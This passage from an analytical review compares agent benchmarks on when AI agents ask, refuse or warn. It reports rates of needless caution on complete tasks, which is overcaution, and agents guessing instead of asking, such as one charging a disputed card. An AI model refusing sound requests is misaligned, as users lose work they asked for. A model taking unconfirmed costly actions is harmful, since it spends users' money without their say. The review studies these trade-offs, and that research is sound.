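
For the three models in the table, the estimates are within about 0.3 percentage points of the published rates. Across all 17 models, they range from about 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 24% for GPT-5.2 and average 14%.

The estimates distinguish models that failed complete tasks through needless caution from models that had trouble with the work. GPT-5 failed about 26% of complete tasks and held back on about 23%, so needless caution explains nearly all its failures. Kimi K2.5 failed 36% but held back on only about 12%. It mostly had trouble with the work, partly because of the software it ran in. When the researchers moved it from the OpenClaw harness to OpenAI's, its success rate on complete tasks rose from 64% to 81%.

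The complete tasks also separate the two leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which have nearly the same paired accuracy. Gemini held back on about 6% of the complete tasks and 68% of the altered ones, while Claude held back on 19% and about 80%. Gemini would suit someone who wants few interruptions, but Claude might be preferable for an agent that takes consequential actions such as canceling flights.

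### Holding back is broader than asking

AgentAbstain counts refusals and warnings as well as questions, so none of these rates is a false-positive rate for questions alone. The share of complete runs that ended with a question must be lower, but the study doesn't report it.

GPT-5.4 judged each run from the agent's last message. Its instructions stated whether the agent was supposed to act or hold back, which could have made it less likely to flag needless caution in a complete run. It disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 4 of 200 runs, each time seeing an abstention where they saw none. Half of the 200 were complete runs, so if all four errors fell there, they would add four percentage points to the false-positive rate, which is most of Gemini 3 Flash's 5.4%.

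In 17.8% of runs on altered versions, the agent took none of the actions it should have avoided, but it also didn't ask the user a question, refuse or give a warning. For Kimi K2.5 the figure was 37.6%. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures, which seems right, because the user gets neither the work nor a chance to supply what is missing.

The agents were also no more careful when the task would change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. They held back in words on 63% of the altered versions of those tasks and on 62% of the altered versions of tasks where the user only wanted information.

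F1 would hide much of this. If the rates of holding back are estimated in the same way, six of the 17 models would have an F1 below 0.667, the score of an agent that always holds back. Gemini 3 Flash would get about 0.61, even though it clearly distinguished the altered tasks from the complete ones, holding back on about 46% of the former and only 5% of the latter. An agent that always holds back would also score 0.667 on Matsnev's ALFWorld-Clarification and WebShop-Clarification.

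### What a cautious instruction changes

Liu and colleagues reran three models on both versions of every task with an extra instruction, worded either mildly or strongly. The mild wording allowed the agent to ask or decline if an important detail was unclear. The strong wording told it to check that the request was unambiguous, consistent and achievable, and never to guess.

In each cell below, the first figure is the share of altered versions the model handled correctly, and the second is the share of complete versions on which it held back:

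| Model | No extra instruction | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.0% / 5.4% | 65.5% / 9.9% | 75.1% / 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.0% / 7.6% | 58.4% / 14.5% | 67.0% / 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% / 18.8% | 87.7% / 29.1% | 92.9% / 40.7% |

The strong instruction raised paired accuracy from 40.1% to 62.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 36.9% to 58.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It lowered paired accuracy from 59.1% to 51.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious. Scoring only the altered versions would have made Claude look better after every change.

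If 100 of 1,000 requests were faulty and these rates carried over, the strong instruction would make Gemini catch about 31 more faulty requests and hold back needlessly on about 55 more sound ones. Claude would catch 14 more and hold back needlessly on 197 more. Gemini's tradeoff could easily be worthwhile for an agent that spends money, but few users seem likely to accept Claude's.

The gains from the strong instruction may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers wrote it with the benchmark's eight kinds of problem in mind and it lists several of them. The mild instruction is closer to what a developer would write without having seen the test. It also improved Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but by less.

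Changing the harness can have a similar effect, even when the instruction stays the same. Claude Opus 4.7 handled 92.2% of the altered versions correctly in OpenClaw, compared with 79.0% in the other harness, but its success on complete versions fell from 76.1% to 69.5%. The Claude models also ran through different providers in the two harnesses, so the software may not explain all of this difference. GPT-5.5's results were nearly the same in both harnesses.

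The result of a single run on any one task depends a good deal on chance. When GPT-5.5 ran the whole benchmark three times, it got 113 pairs right every time and 88 wrong every time, while its results on the other 50 varied between runs. Its overall paired accuracy varied by only 2.5 points, so the total is more stable than the result on any one pair.

### EA-Bench: almost no questions on complete tasks

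EA-Bench comes closer to counting questions directly because it gives agents a tool for asking the user and logs each use. Wan and colleagues tested nine models on 63 complete tasks (33 on an easier track and 30 on a harder one) and on versions that lacked facts, contradicted themselves or contained distractions.

On the easier complete tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked for an average of 0.2 facts per run, and the other eight models averaged 0.0. These averages are rounded, so a model with 0.0 over 33 runs may have asked one question, but no more. Kimi K3 did so when it asked about the delivery address in the run described earlier. GPT-6 Astra used the tool an average of 0.1 times per run, which means two to four times in total, so it interrupted at most four of the 33 users (12%).

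These rates are low, but 33 tasks are too few to show that they are very low. An agent that asked a question on one task has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 15%, and an agent that never asked could still have a true rate of up to about 9%.

The incomplete versions make the low rates less impressive. The table shows five of the models on the 23 easier tasks with the mildest omissions. A "confirmed" pass is one in which the agent had obtained the facts it needed instead of guessing:

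| Model | Uses of the question tool per complete run | Uses per incomplete run | Incomplete tasks passed | Confirmed passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.1 | 1.0 | 19 | 19 |
| HY4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 18 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 18 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 12 | 6 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.2 | 12 | 5 |

An agent uses the tool at least once in any run where it asks a question, so an average of 0.6 uses per run means that it asked in at most about 60% of runs. Every model except GPT-6 Astra averaged between 0.2 and 0.6, so each asked nothing in at least a third of these runs. Seed 2.1 Pro asked nothing in at least three quarters of them.

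GPT-6 Astra asked the most on complete tasks but was still easily the best of the nine models at deciding when to ask. A ranking by false-positive rate alone would have put it at or near the bottom. It asked a few needless questions, but all 19 of its confirmed passes relied on facts it had obtained, while half of GPT-5.5's came from correct guesses.

An agent that guesses instead of asking can cost the user money. In one task, the agent must check out a shopping cart with the card the user specified. HY4 did this correctly on the complete version. When the information about the card conflicted, it charged one of the cards without asking, and the payment failed the test's check.

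On the 12 easier versions that only add distracting material, eight of the models asked for no facts. But on the six with the most distraction, Seed 2.1 Pro used the question tool about three times, though it was recorded as requesting no facts. The model may have sent messages that asked for no particular fact, or the logs may have been incomplete. Either way, counting only requested facts would have missed those interruptions.

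### A clean score on the harder track

On EA-Bench's harder track, no model asked for any facts on the 30 complete tasks. For eight of the nine models, this isn't evidence of restraint, because they averaged 0.0 uses of the question tool under every condition, including those with missing and contradictory facts. Their recall was about zero, and so was their Youden's J. They behaved like Qwen 3 Coder in the 2025 coding test.

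GPT-6 Astra was again the exception, averaging 0.3 uses per run on the seven harder tasks with the mildest omissions, and more when the omissions or contradictions were larger.

The difficulty of the tasks may explain some of the cases where agents didn't ask about missing facts. The tasks are long professional assignments, such as combining thousands of service records with an inventory and a set of budgets to produce a workbook. With complete instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 54 out of 100 and the others scored between 0 and 18. Gemini 3.5 Flash used an average of 99 of its 100 permitted actions and scored 0. An agent struggling to open the files and produce a usable report may never reach the decision that depends on the missing fact.

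Wan and colleagues make the same point about scores, which can't fall much when information is removed if the model can barely do the complete task. The point also applies to questions, so before interpreting a low false-positive rate, an evaluator should check that the agent can do a fair number of the complete tasks and that it asks questions on at least some of the incomplete ones.

### What models from 2024 said about their own information

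FAIL-TALMS, the source of the weather example, dates from an earlier generation of models. Before each task, Treviño and colleagues asked the model whether the request contained enough information, and it could reply yes, no or "I don't know". Counting the last two replies as noticing a gap gives:

| Model | Reported a gap in an incomplete request | Reported a gap in a complete request |
|---|---|---|
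| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3 405B | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen 72B | 8% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% |

The models almost never flagged a complete version as incomplete, mostly because they almost always answered that nothing was missing. Larger models were not reliably better at detecting gaps, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama detected more than the 405-billion-parameter one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that detected at least a quarter of the gaps, and it missed more than half.

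How often the models reported missing information was a poor guide to how often they asked for it. In a further experiment that gave them a tool for consulting a person, GPT-4o reported a gap in 21% of incomplete requests but used the tool on 58%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 51% and 61%. The questions raised GPT-4o's success rate on incomplete requests from 36% to 61% and Claude's from 31% to 61%, compared with 68% and 67% on complete requests.

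The study doesn't report how often the models consulted the person on complete requests, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate from it. The closest evidence comes from complete requests for which Treviño and colleagues had removed a necessary tool. GPT-4o consulted the person on 12% of those and Claude on 23%. These aren't false positives, because asking for help is sensible when a necessary tool is missing. But the rates rule out the simplest explanation for the higher rates on incomplete requests, which is that the models consulted the person about everything.

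### Silence or needless questions

Across these three benchmarks, agents made more mistakes on incomplete tasks than on complete ones:

| Benchmark | Models | What the test recorded | Mistakes on complete tasks | Mistakes on incomplete or altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-TALMS | 2024 | A direct answer about whether information was missing | 0% to 6% | 58% to 98% |
| AgentAbstain | Mostly 2025 and 2026 | A question, refusal or warning in the last message | About 5% to 24% | About 20% to 54% |
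| EA-Bench, easier track | 2026 | Use of a question tool | At most one run in 33 for most models | At least a third of runs for eight of nine models |

The tests recorded different things, and AgentAbstain's figures cover all eight kinds of problem, so the rows don't show how one ability changed over time. Still, the direction is the same in each row. In AgentAbstain, all 17 models had a positive *c*, meaning they leaned towards acting, although for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 the lean was too small to distinguish from zero.

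Newer models haven't steadily become more willing to ask. By the same estimates, GPT-5.4 held back on about 21% of AgentAbstain's complete tasks and 71% of the altered ones, while its successor, GPT-5.5, held back on 9% and 66%. GPT-5.5 was clearly better at telling the two kinds of task apart, and it was also readier to act. DeepSeek V4 Pro was mostly just readier to act than V3.2, holding back on 8% of complete tasks (down from 13%) and 46% of altered ones (down from 56%). Liu and colleagues suggest that training that rewards action could produce this pattern, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

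GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which appear in both recent benchmarks, each held back on about 8% or 9% of AgentAbstain's complete tasks but asked at most once on the 33 easier complete tasks in EA-Bench. AgentAbstain's broader definition of holding back may explain the gap. Chance may also explain it, since an agent with a true rate of 8% would ask on no more than one of 33 tasks about a quarter of the time.

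Some evidence does suggest that agents ask needless questions. The data-science test by Stoisser and colleagues made agents choose whether to ask before they started. Under its permissive instruction, several recent models asked about nearly every complete task. Pochampally's models also asked more when they chose from a menu. How often agents ask needlessly seems to depend heavily on whether the test explicitly presents the choice.

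The results of a November 2026 study on reference resolution in dialogue (working out what a phrase like "the red one" refers to) are harder to reconcile with the rest. One instruction-tuned model asked on 51.9% of the episodes that needed no question but on only 26.1% of the ambiguous ones, missing the other 73.9%. Because the model both asked unnecessarily and failed to ask when it should have, telling it to ask less would presumably have also removed some of its few useful questions.

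On tool-use tasks, most recent agents are more likely to miss a problem in a faulty request than to hold back needlessly on a sound one. The second error may still be more common in use if most requests are sound. If 100 of 1,000 requests were faulty, an agent with the average error rates in AgentAbstain would miss about 38 of them and hold back needlessly on about 130 of the sound ones. An agent that asked on one in 33 complete tasks and missed a third of the incomplete ones, roughly the best that EA-Bench's figures allow for Kimi K3, would miss at least 33 faulty requests and interrupt about 27 users needlessly. Which mistake is more common in use therefore depends on whether the false-positive rate is closer to 3% or 14%, and 33 complete tasks are too few to determine that for any one model.
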